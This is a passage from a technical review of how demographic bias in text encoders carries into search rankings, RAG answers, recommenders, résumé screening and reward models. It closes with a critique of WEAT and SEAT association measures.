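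Dutta argues that very small differences in similarity can still matter because they change ranks. Across the six encoders, adding a descriptor moved a report by an average of 1.82 to 7.44 places. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 had the smallest similarity gap between racial conditions, 0.0043, but the largest average movement, 7.44 places. By comparison, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had a gap of 0.0193 and an average movement of 6.24 places. A likely explanation is that ada-002's scores are close together, so a very small change moves a report past many others. A developer who chose the encoder with the smallest similarity gap would therefore have chosen the one with the least stable ranking.

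The figures for how far reports moved need careful interpretation, however. Dutta ranked all five versions of every report together, so a report could lose several places to other versions of itself, which a real police database would not contain. The measure also counts a rise of seven places the same as a fall of seven. And the experiment has no control with an ordinary adjective such as "tall", which might move reports just as far. The average of 7.44 places shows that one word can reorder the results, but not that reports about Black suspects, for example, fall by that much.

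It is also unclear who such a skew would harm, though it would let race affect a search that had nothing to do with race. Dutta worries that investigators would see too many White suspects and miss others. Police would then direct more attention at White people and leave some crimes by people of other races unsolved, which would harm the victims of those crimes.

Dutta advises comparing encoders before buying one. Replacing all-MiniLM-L6-v2 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small reduced the similarity gap by 67% and the average movement from 6.24 places to 1.82. Many search systems also pass the top results to a second model that reorders them, but Dutta did not test this step. In a thesis proposal, *Auditing and Mitigating Demographic Bias in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems*, Dutta (2026) plans to repeat the experiment with real police records and to follow the skew through a reordering model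 and a language model.

### From the retrieved document to the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, the language model has its own biases, and its answer may or may not reflect the retrieved document. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of an encoder's bias carries over into the generated answer.

The study used two sets of questions. The gender questions ask for the name of a public figure, as in "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?", and either a man or a woman can be a correct answer. The political questions offer a liberal and a conservative statement on an issue such as gun control and ask the model to choose. The same score applies to every part of the system. Each answer or document counts +1 if it is about a woman or takes the conservative side, −1 if it is about a man or takes the liberal side, and 0 if it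 does both or neither. The skew is the average over all questions, so it runs from −1 to 1.

Kim and colleagues measured the encoder's skew $E$ from the top document it retrieved for each question, the language model's skew $L$ from its answers without any document, and the whole system's skew $R$ from its answers with that document. The encoder was GTE-base, a small model with 109 million parameters. On the test questions, its skew was −0.25 for gender and −0.43 for politics. These figures include any skew in the document collection, since an encoder can only retrieve documents the collection contains.

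| Language model | Gender: alone | Gender: with retrieval | Politics: alone | Politics: with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.61 | −0.56 | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | −0.81 | −0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.53 | −0.51 | −0.14 | −0.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.67 | −0.66 | −0.81 | −0.52 |

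Kim and colleagues changed only the encoder to find out what it contributes. They trained GTE-base further on pairs in which documents about women, or with conservative views, counted as matches, and documents about men, or with liberal views, counted as non-matches. By varying the length and strength of this training, they produced 120 encoders, 60 for gender and 60 for political views. Training each one took less than two hours on one graphics processor. On a small validation collection with equal numbers of documents about men and women, the gender skew rose from −0.52 in the original encoder to as high as 1.00, meaning every top result was about a woman.

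They then took 20 encoders for each task, spread evenly over the range of skews, and connected each to all six language models. The resulting 240 systems fell close to straight lines, which Kim and colleagues describe as

$$R=s\cdot E+L+\varepsilon$$

The slope $s$ is the sensitivity. At $s=1$, all of a change in the encoder's skew reaches the answers, and at $s=0$, none of it does. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is noise from other sources, such as document quality.

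Ignoring noise, a system with $s=0.6$ and $L=-0.3$ has a skew of 0.6 × (−0.25) − 0.3 = −0.45 when its encoder's skew is −0.25. Raising the encoder's skew to 0.5 brings the system's skew to 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0, so a clearly skewed encoder balances the system, while a neutral one would leave it at −0.3. If $s$ were only 0.1, the same change in the encoder would move the system's skew from −0.325 to −0.25. Full balance would then require an encoder skew of 3, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1.

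The real systems followed this pattern on gender. The encoders that balanced them had skews of about 0.3 to 0.4 in favour of women. In one system, changing the encoder was enough to offset the bias of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model several thousand times the encoder's size. For example, Kim and colleagues asked who is known for leading a movement for civil rights and social justice. The original encoder retrieved a passage on Martin Luther King Jr., and the 405B model answered "Martin Luther King Jr." One of the retrained encoders retrieved a passage about Rosa Parks, and the model named her instead.

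Both answers are correct, so a user who checked the facts would find nothing wrong. A developer who relied on standard benchmarks would not have seen much either. Kim and colleagues scored how relevant the top result was on seven public retrieval tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original encoder scored 0.526, the encoders that balanced the gender answers scored 0.519 to 0.528, and those that balanced the political answers scored 0.481 to 0.526. Kim and colleagues were trying to make systems fairer, but the same training would presumably also work for tilting a balanced system.

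### How far to trust the straight line

The equation's slope is well supported, but the rest of the equation fits the table of skews less well. Llama 3.1 8B has a political skew of −0.85 on its own. The encoder also leans left, so the equation without its noise term predicts that retrieval will push the system below −0.85. The system's actual skew was −0.50. The noise term would have to add at least 0.35 here, and a similar amount for the other two Llama models and Mistral, which is too regular to be noise.

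A simpler reading is that a document partly replaces the language model's own leaning instead of adding to it. In all six political systems, the result lies between the skews of the language model and the encoder, as it would if the system averaged them. The gender results do not consistently follow this pattern. It is safer for a developer to estimate the equation's slope and starting point from the complete system than to calculate them from separate measurements of its parts.

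Sensitivity to the document also varied widely. All six language models followed it closely on gender. Kim and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which has taught models to avoid stereotypes about pronouns and jobs but not to balance the names they mention. On politics, the models followed the document less, even though the prompt told them to choose "based on the CONTEXT". The Gemma models were the least sensitive. Given the same conservative passage on energy policy, Llama 3.1 8B switched to the free-market answer, while Gemma 2 9B stayed with government investment. Qwen 2 7B had a strong political leaning and such low sensitivity that no encoder could offset the leaning.

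A skewed encoder does not automatically produce skewed political answers. But sensitivity to the retrieved documents varies by language model, and the encoder's publisher does not control which model a developer uses. These models all date from 2024 or earlier. Kim and colleagues suspect that larger models are more sensitive because they follow instructions better. If they are right, current assistants may follow their documents more closely than these models did.

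The political measurements are also less reliable than the gender ones. A language model labeled the slant of each document, and its labels matched those of human judges 60% of the time on a small sample. The human judges agreed with each other only 64% of the time.

### Several documents at once

Kim and colleagues gave the language model one document, whereas most real systems supply several. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the equation with a separate weight for each position in the list:

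$$R=w_1E_1+w_2E_2+\dots+w_kE_k+L+\varepsilon$$

For each question, they retrieved relevant documents from both groups, then chose at random which group would fill each position, with probabilities they set. This let them directly control the skew at each position without retraining an encoder. They fitted the weights on some settings and used them to predict the answers in others.

On politics, the predictions accounted for 90% to 99% of the variation for all four language models, whether the list held two, three or five documents. On gender, they were almost perfect with two documents, but with five they accounted for 40% of the variation for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 8B put most of its weight on the first documents, while Qwen 2.5 7B spread its weights fairly evenly on politics and gave more weight to later documents on gender. A few weights in the five-document gender tests were negative,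 so a document about a woman in one of those positions went with slightly more answers naming men. Zhao and colleagues suggest that redundant or conflicting documents interfere with each other.

In all the models, any single position mattered less as the list grew longer. An encoder that ranks one skewed document first will therefore have less influence on a system that reads five documents than on one that reads only the first, but an encoder that skews the whole list does not lose influence in this way.

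### When retrieval makes answers less skewed

Zhao and colleagues also compared each language model with and without ordinary retrieval. Retrieval reduced Llama's political skew from −0.72 to −0.30 when the model read one document from a politically balanced collection. But it increased Llama's gender skew from −0.07 to −0.80 when the document came from a collection of historical biographies, most of them about men. That collection had a skew of −0.49, which the ranking increased to −0.80 among the top results.

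Some of the apparent increases arose because the models refused fewer questions. Without retrieved documents, Mistral 7B refused to answer all of the gender questions and Gemma refused 97% of them. A refusal counts as zero, so both models looked balanced. With one document, the refusal rate fell to 1% for Mistral and 15% for Gemma, and the answers leaned heavily towards men. Retrieval may have created that leaning or revealed one that the refusals had hidden.

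Two other teams reached opposite conclusions about whether retrieval makes stereotyping worse. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, used questions that can't be answered from the information given. For example, a model is told that a man and a woman were late for a meeting, then asked which of them was the secretary. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that reverse the stereotype. For gender questions, GPT-3.5 scored 5.2 without retrieval, 14.5 with documents that expressed stereotypes and 4.5 with documents that reversed them. All 16 language models in the study showed more gender stereotyping with stereotyped documents than without retrieval. The effect was much weaker when the question came with enough information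 to answer it.

Parihar and Cheng (2026) found in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* that retrieval reduced stereotyping. Their main measure compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped and a non-stereotyped word in the same sentence, and higher scores mean more bias. Llama 3 8B scored 2.72 without retrieval, 2.33 with passages from Wikipedia and 2.31 with passages from a general web collection. Bias fell in nine of the ten categories, but not in socio-economic status.

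The difference in documents probably explains most of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues built their collection from single sentences in bias tests, such as "women don't know how to drive". Parihar and Cheng used 250-word passages of ordinary text, most of which probably had little to do with the stereotype being tested. Their result also depended on whether the model reasoned step by step before answering. When it did, it scored 2.77 without retrieval but 3.41 and 3.53 with it, so retrieval now increased the bias. Many assistants today reason before answering, so this condition is more relevant, although the result comes from single runs with small models.

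Zhang and colleagues also compared retrievers, and keyword search again did badly. With GPT-3.5 and the full collection, the keyword method BM25 led to a bias score of 17.4, against 11.3 and 9.8 for two dense retrievers, even though it fetched the smallest share of stereotyped documents. The order was different for some other language models. Bias rose sharply with the first three documents retrieved, then levelled off or fell after about five, perhaps because the later ones were less relevant.

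These comparisons reveal little about the encoder's own effect, because turning retrieval on adds an encoder, a document collection and a longer prompt at the same time, and any of them may change the answers. Skew could fall after retrieval is turned on even if the encoder itself increases it. Dutta and Kanungo (2026), in *Governing Demographic Bias Across AI Retrieval Systems*, also found that measurements of racial bias in a police setting differed between the embeddings, the search results and the final ranking. To isolate the encoder's effect, a developer has to swap only the encoder and keep the documents and the language model the same, as Kim and colleagues did.

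## Effects on recommendation, hiring and reward models

Developers can score podcasts for a listener or applicants for a job with the same vector comparison that search engines use to rank documents. Many recommenders learn their vectors from what people click, buy or play instead of from text, and these vectors can encode gender even if the data doesn't list anyone's gender.

### Learning gender from listening habits

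A latent factor recommender gives every user $u$ a vector $p_u$ and every item $i$ a vector $q_i$. The product of the two predicts whether the user will want the item. The numbers start out random. In the simplest version, each observation $y$ (1 if the user played the item, 0 if not) leads to a small correction:

$$e=y-p_u\cdot q_i\qquad p_u\leftarrow p_u+\eta\,e\,q_i\qquad q_i\leftarrow q_i+\eta\,e\,p_u$$

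Here $e$ is the prediction error and $\eta$ is a small step size. The correction moves the two vectors closer together if the user played the item and the prediction was too low, and moves them apart if the prediction was too high. After many corrections, podcasts with the same audience have similar vectors, and so do people with the same habits.

Listening habits can reveal gender. Suppose a service has equal numbers of men and women, and someone follows three podcasts whose audiences are each 70% male. If the three choices are independent among men and among women, the odds that this person is a man are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13 to 1. Vectors that accurately predict what people listen to will contain much of the same information.

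Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias*, measured this effect in a podcast recommender at Spotify. They use the term attribute association bias for vectors that are systematically closer to one group than to another. The recommender was a neural network that selects candidates for later stages to rank. They took the vectors of 31,181 English-language podcasts and of 9,500 female and 9,500 male users in the United States, then compared true crime, which has mostly female listeners, with sports, which has mostly male ones. The association of a podcast $v$ is its average similarity to female users $F$ minus its average similarity to male users $M$:

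$$\text{EAA}(v)=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{a\in F}\cos(v,a)-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{b\in M}\cos(v,b)$$

The measure adapts WEAT, the test for word vectors. Beattie and colleagues added up the scores in each genre and subtracted the sports total from the true-crime total. They calculated an effect size by dividing the difference between the two genre averages by the standard deviation of all the scores. Finally, they retrained the recommender without gender as an input.

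| Measure | Gender as an input | Gender removed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between genre totals | 612 | 481 |
| Effect size | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Accuracy of predicting gender from a user's vector | 99.3% | 82–83% |
| Accuracy of predicting gender from three podcasts in a user's history | 83.2% | 82.9% |

Removing gender cut the difference between the totals by about a fifth. The spread of the associations shrank almost as much, so the effect size barely changed and the two genres remained about as distinct as before.

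The last row matters most in practice. The average vector of three podcasts predicted a listener's gender about 83% of the time with either version. Companies often reuse such vectors in other models, so a team that deliberately left gender out of its model could reintroduce it through the podcast vectors without noticing.

Some other results depend heavily on the choice of measure. Beattie and colleagues attribute most of the bias to sports, whose total was −521, compared with 91 for true crime, but a total grows with the number of podcasts in the genre. The average similarity to a gender direction, calculated as the difference between the average male and female user, was −0.234 for sports and 0.138 for true crime. With a direction from a trained classifier, the averages were −0.142 and 0.132, almost equal in size. A direction calculated from random pairs of men and women failed a significance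 check and was nearly perpendicular to the others, so it probably captured something other than gender.

It's not obvious that a recommender should lack these associations. If women listen to more true crime, a system that predicts listening well will place true crime closer to women. Once gender is no longer an input, a man and a woman whose listening history and other details are the same should also get the same recommendations. Beattie and colleagues worry that the system could push people towards stereotyped listening they would not otherwise have taken up. They measured vectors rather than recommendations, so they could not test how skew in one relates to skew in the other. Kim and colleagues found a linear relation between an encoder's skew and the skew of generated answers.

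### Recommenders that read text

A new podcast or job advertisement has no history of clicks, so a recommender may use a text encoder to compute the item's vector from its description. The survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) warns that biases from pretraining can enter when a language model encodes items, ranks them or models users. Some of the available evidence comes from prompted models rather than encoders. In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) found gendered and cultural stereotypes when Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 recommended music, films and colleges from little more than a person's age, gender or language. An encoder built from one of these models could behave differently.

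A recommender for jobs and résumés provides more direct evidence. In *ConFit v2*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) further trained existing text encoders on résumés that employers had accepted or rejected. They normally remove gender from the data. To test for bias, they put it back and counted the men among the top ten résumés for each job. The share of men rose from 70.4% to 75.6%, although only about 15% of candidates had stated their gender. The increase is better evidence of skew than the male majority itself, since men made up 72% of the candidates in the data.

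Yu and colleagues also trained the encoder with hard negatives, non-matching résumés that it already scored highly for a job but not at the very top. The share of men was lower, at 66.7% without gender and 69.7% with it. Hard negatives made source bias worse in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, but their formula for the effect of style could explain both results. Hard-negative résumés probably come from the same fields as accepted ones and have a similar mix of men and women, which would make gender less useful for telling them apart.

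The way developers retrain an encoder can also change its associations. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, compared encoders of the kind used for job matching. Distillation, which trains a model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs, lowered the average similarity between male and female biographies in the same profession from 0.776 to 0.599. Yadav counts this as more gender bias, but the similarity would also fall if all the biographies had moved further apart. After Yadav centred the vectors on their average, the difference was unstable and sometimes reversed. The distilled model also favoured stereotyped sentences about professions on a separate test, while the original showed no significant preference. Yadav did not test whether either change affected a ranking of candidates.

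### Names on résumés

The best-known test of embeddings in hiring, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), measured rankings. It used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. Wilson and Caliskan put a name at the top of each résumé, varying only the first name and keeping the surname Williams. They used 120 first names that Americans associate with Black or White men or women.

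E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral then scored the résumés against the job descriptions, for a total of more than three million comparisons. These encoders led the MTEB retrieval ranking for large open encoders in April 2024. They are not independent examples, because all three descend from the language model Mistral 7B and SFR is a retrained version of E5.

For each job description, Wilson and Caliskan selected the 10% of résumés with the highest similarity. They then tested whether the groups of names appeared equally often in that selection. Three encoders and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison.

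| Groups compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black men and Black women | 14.8% | 66.7% | 18.5% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |

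These percentages are shares of tests. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of them, which does not give the size of the advantage or mean that 85% of the selected applicants were White. As in Dutta's experiment with police reports, each document competed with copies of itself under other names. Twenty résumés with 80 names each make 1,600 documents, enough that even a small advantage can be statistically significant.

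The overall preference for male names also fits poorly with the last two rows, where women's names did better more often than men's within each race. The overall test selected from all four groups at once, which may explain the conflict. Even so, the disadvantage for Black men is much better supported than a general preference for men.

### How common a name is

Wilson and Caliskan deliberately chose White names about 5.5 times as common in text as the Black men's names, which matches the ratio of White to Black people in the United States. When they repeated the test with White names about as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, and Black names were favoured in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

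The version that matters depends on the question. An employer needs to know what happens to real applicants. If Black applicants tend to have rarer names, an encoder that penalises rare names will put them at a disadvantage. But a researcher who wants to know whether the encoder associates race itself with suitability has to compare names that are equally common.

Neither set of names isolates race perfectly. The rarer White names include Wilbert and Bennie, which may suggest an older applicant. The name counts come from Dolma, a public text collection, because Mistral's training data are secret. These counts seem to include other uses of the same word, since "May" is counted as more common than "John", presumably because of the month. The experiment shows that names change who gets selected, but not how much of the effect is due to race.

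Names also strongly influence embeddings outside hiring. *What is in a name?* (2025) compared a short story with one that had the same plot but different names and one that had the same name but a different plot. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small gave the first a similarity to the original of 0.755 and the second 0.826.

### Other encoders and trivial changes

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of four commercial encoders, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. The results differed between groups, but no group was favoured across all four encoders. With Cohere's encoder, White women were the most selected group in 48% of cases and Black men in 4%. With Mistral's, White men were the most selected in 73% and White women in 5%.

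They also measured how often a résumé in the top $n$ dropped out after a small change:

$$\text{exclusion}_n=\frac{\text{top-}n\text{ résumés that fall below place }n\text{ after the change}}{n}$$

Changing the name to one associated with another race or gender removed 46% of résumés from the top five on average, but changing it to a similarly common name from the same group had a similar effect. With Mistral's encoder, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of the top five. Much of the change in rankings therefore has nothing to do with race or gender, and a developer who tested only name changes between groups would mistake general instability for bias.

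Instability alone does not explain these results, because changing a man's name to a woman's should then have about the same effect as the reverse. With Mistral's encoder, 63% of the top five dropped out when a male name became female, but only 28% when a female name became male. The other three encoders were more sensitive to changes from female to male.

The racial difference grew when résumés also included awards, clubs and volunteering that suggested the applicant's background. Changing both the name and these details from White to Black excluded 16 percentage points more résumés than changing the name alone, compared with 3 points more for changes from Black to White.

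The experiment also shows how much the share of significant tests depends on sample size. Seshadri and colleagues found a significant difference between groups in an average of 3.7% of tests on individual job postings, and in 30.7% of tests when they combined the postings for each occupation. Wilson and Caliskan's 85.1% is therefore not directly comparable with percentages from studies of a different size.

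### Résumés without names

An employer could delete names before computing the embeddings. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested this with nine encoders and 24,000 artificial applicant profiles, half of them male and half female. With the original biographies, a classifier predicted gender correctly 97% to 99.5% of the time. After the removal of names, pronouns and titles, it was still right 74.5% to 80.2% of the time. (It also had access to structured data such as education and experience, so not all of this information necessarily came from the text.)

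They then trained a scoring model on ratings with a deliberate gender bias, as an employer might unknowingly do with past hiring decisions. The profiles also had unbiased ratings, which the researchers used to list the 100 best applicants. With the original biographies, the scoring model's top 100 included 90% to 98% of the men on that list, but only 35% to 47% of the women. Without explicit gender words, it included 78% to 86% of the men and 61% to 71% of the women.

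Deleting these words greatly reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. The skew came from bias in the ratings, which the embeddings allowed the scoring model to reproduce, whereas in Wilson and Caliskan's experiment the ranking came directly from the similarity between a résumé and a job description. An encoder can therefore contribute to a skewed result even if it does not favour men itself, because its vectors reveal who is a man.

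### From encoders to chat models

Results from early 2024 may not describe the encoders that companies use now. Among chat models, the direction of racial bias seems to have changed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models whether to call back applicants whose profiles differed only in name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant difference.

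Gao and colleagues think the likely cause is the training that teaches chat models how to behave. Contrastive training has a different aim, so encoders may not have changed in the same way. The claim of a reversal also rests on one model from 2023.

A human reviewer may not correct a skewed ranking. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that had racial preferences. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) notes that few laws require audits of hiring systems. Courts may still examine some of them. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that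 its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true.

### Reward models and the values of their base models

A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's answer, and developers use these scores to train language models to give answers that people prefer. It is a scorer built on a reused language model, not an encoder. Its training data are pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and for a question $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, the standard loss is

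$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

$r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. The formula does not refer to the underlying language model, so one might expect two reward models trained on the same pairs to end up with the same values.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading reward models, all built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing instead. The paper then compared the ranks of agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern individual goals, with those of communion words, such as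 "love" and "friends", which concern relationships. Both groups came from a word list used in psychology.

Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is medium by convention. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as expected if the ranks reflect approval. The difference is relative, because even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten best answers, an average of 3.67 against 2.33. The Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

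The results for moral concepts are less clear. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, both as the greatest thing and as the worst. That looks more like a general tendency to use such words than like approval of authority.

Christian and colleagues traced the difference between agency and communion back to the language models. It was already present in the probabilities that small versions of Llama and Gemma assigned to the words, even before any training on human preferences. To look for differences without a word list, they scored every token that the two models share:

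$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q-\log p)$$

$p$ is the token's probability in Gemma and $q$ its probability in Llama. The first factor keeps tokens that are improbable in both models from dominating the results. A word with probabilities of 0.4 in Gemma and 0.1 in Llama scores −0.35, while a meaningless token with probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion scores almost zero despite its much larger ratio. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller Llama and Gemma models. This method shows how two models differ but not whether either is neutral. The same limit applies to comparing a suspect encoder with a reference model.

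Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models showed a large gap even after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team used a method designed to preserve the original model's language abilities.

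By analogy, an encoder built on a language model may also inherit some of that model's values, and encoders built on different language models may still differ in their values after training on the same pairs. But encoders often train on far more pairs than these reward models did, and for a different task. One-word answers also don't show how a system would rank whole documents. Researchers could easily adapt Christian and colleagues' training experiment by training encoders from different language models on the same search data and comparing which documents they rank first.

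## Measuring associations in an embedding space

Comparing rankings requires a document collection, realistic queries and a working search system. Examining the vectors alone takes much less work. Researchers call a measure intrinsic if it uses only the geometry of the vectors, and extrinsic if it uses an application's results. If intrinsic measures were reliable, a developer could check an encoder once, before building anything with it.

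### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known intrinsic measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues used to find stereotypes in word vectors. It uses two lists of target words, such as career words $X$ and care words $Y$, and two lists of attribute words, such as male words $A$ and female words $B$. The score of a single word $w$ is

$$s(w)=\overline{\cos}(w,A)-\overline{\cos}(w,B)$$

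The bar marks an average over all the words in a list, so a positive score means that the word is closer, on average, to the male words. The effect size compares the two target lists:

$$d=\frac{\bar{s}_X-\bar{s}_Y}{\text{SD}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_X$ and $\bar{s}_Y$ are the average scores of the two target lists, and SD is the standard deviation of the scores across all target words.

Suppose two career words score 0.30 and 0.20, and two care words score −0.10 and −0.20. The averages are 0.25 and −0.15, a difference of 0.40. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.238, so the effect size is 0.40/0.238 = 1.68.

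If every score were ten times smaller, the difference would be 0.04 and the standard deviation 0.0238, but the effect size would still be 1.68. The effect size therefore shows how consistently the two lists differ, not how strong the associations are. An encoder can get the same effect size whether gender barely affects similarity or dominates it.

Researchers also calculate the standard deviation in two ways. Brunet and colleagues use the sample version, as does this example. With four words, that version limits the effect size to 1.73. The population version gives a slightly smaller standard deviation, which raises the example's effect size to 1.94 and the limit to 2.

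To check whether a difference could be due to chance, WEAT uses a permutation test. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal lists in every possible way, and calculates the following statistic for each division:

$$S=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)-\sum_{y\in Y}s(y)$$

The p-value is the share of divisions with a larger statistic than the real one. Four words allow only six divisions:

| First list | Second list | Statistic |
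|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.20 (the real division) | −0.10, −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.30, −0.10 | 0.20, −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.30, −0.20 | 0.20, −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.20, −0.10 | 0.30, −0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.20, −0.20 | 0.30, −0.10 | −0.20 |
| −0.10, −0.20 | 0.30, 0.20 | −0.80 |

No division gives a larger test statistic than the real one, so the formula gives a p-value of zero. That zero comes from counting only strictly larger values, so it isn't overwhelming evidence. If the real division counts too, the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, the smallest possible in a test with four words.

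Real tests use longer lists. Caliskan and colleagues compared eight male and eight female names, which can be split evenly between the two lists in 12,870 ways. The association of men with careers and women with family had an effect size of 1.81 and a p-value below 0.001. In people who took the Implicit Association Test, the effect size was 0.72. The larger effect size doesn't mean the vectors are more biased than people, because WEAT measures effects across words rather than across people.

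An association with a high score may still be accurate. Caliskan and colleagues also scored 50 occupation words by their closeness to female words, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. Using an accurate association to rank individual applicants can still be unfair, but the score alone isn't enough to judge that.

### How the score can mislead

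WEAT can confirm that an association exists but can't prove that there is none, because it detects only whether one list of target words leans further than the other towards the same attribute. *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) shows that the effect size can be zero even when every target word is biased. Suppose one list contains "engineer" (with an association score of 0.30) and "secretary" (−0.30), and the other contains "surgeon" (0.30) and "nurse" (−0.30). Both lists average zero, so the effect size is zero. If all four words scored 0.30, the standard deviation would be zero and the effect size undefined.

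A larger effect size doesn't necessarily mean a clearer stereotype. When Schröder and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on a shorter list of job titles, the stereotypically male and female jobs were easier to tell apart, but the effect size was lower.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. In GloVe and word2vec, the length of a word's vector depends on how common the word is, and cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths. Suppose a neutral word's vector has length 1 and a dot product of 1 with both a male word's vector and a female word's vector. If the male vector has length 2 and the female vector has length 2.5, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4. The neutral word then scores 0.1 towards male only because the male and female words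 differ in frequency.

The same mechanism can also hide a real association, so it does not always cause overestimates. If the product with the female word were 1.25 instead of 1, both cosines would be 0.5 and the word would score zero. The problem is small for pairs such as "man" and "woman", which are about equally common, but could be larger for lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. It also matters less for studying a search engine than for studying language, because a search engine that ranks by cosine similarity will rank differently when the cosines differ, whatever the cause.

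Ethayarajh and colleagues also criticize the test because its result can depend on the choice of words. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". They describe both results as highly significant, but two target words can be divided in only two ways, so the p-value of zero again results from the strict inequality. With one target word on each side, the effect size is also always 2 or −2 (using the population standard deviation), however small the similarities. The reversal is still a good reason not to trust very short word lists.

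Longer lists help, but somebody still has to think of the right words. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an expert in the United States who doesn't think of testing for caste and so misses a bias against certain Indian surnames. The paper describes a method that generates the tests automatically. In a crowdsourcing study, the associations the method found were largely consistent with human stereotypes. The paper also argues that if such a search finds nothing, this is evidence that the embedding lacks bias. That is reasonable for the names and words the search covers, and better than relying on one fixed list, but it doesn't rule out bias in other associations.

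### From words to sentences

Encoders usually work on sentences or whole documents. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted WEAT by putting its words into simple templates, such as "This is Katie" and "There is love", and comparing the sentence vectors. The resulting Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) keeps WEAT's formulas.

Newer models appeared less biased. The association of names with career and family had an effect size of 1.74 when the sentence vector was an average of GloVe word vectors, but only 0.08 in BERT, an early transformer from Google. May and colleagues warn against reading this as progress, because the test was erratic. Comparing mathematics with the arts should give roughly the same result as comparing science with the arts, but the p-values were 0.00001 and 0.14 respectively with BERT, and 0.89 and 0.0001 with the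 early language model GPT.

May and colleagues offer two explanations. The templates may carry more meaning than expected, or cosine similarity may be a poor measure of similarity for these models. The first could apply to any encoder, but the second probably matters less for current encoders because contrastive training is designed to make the cosine meaningful.

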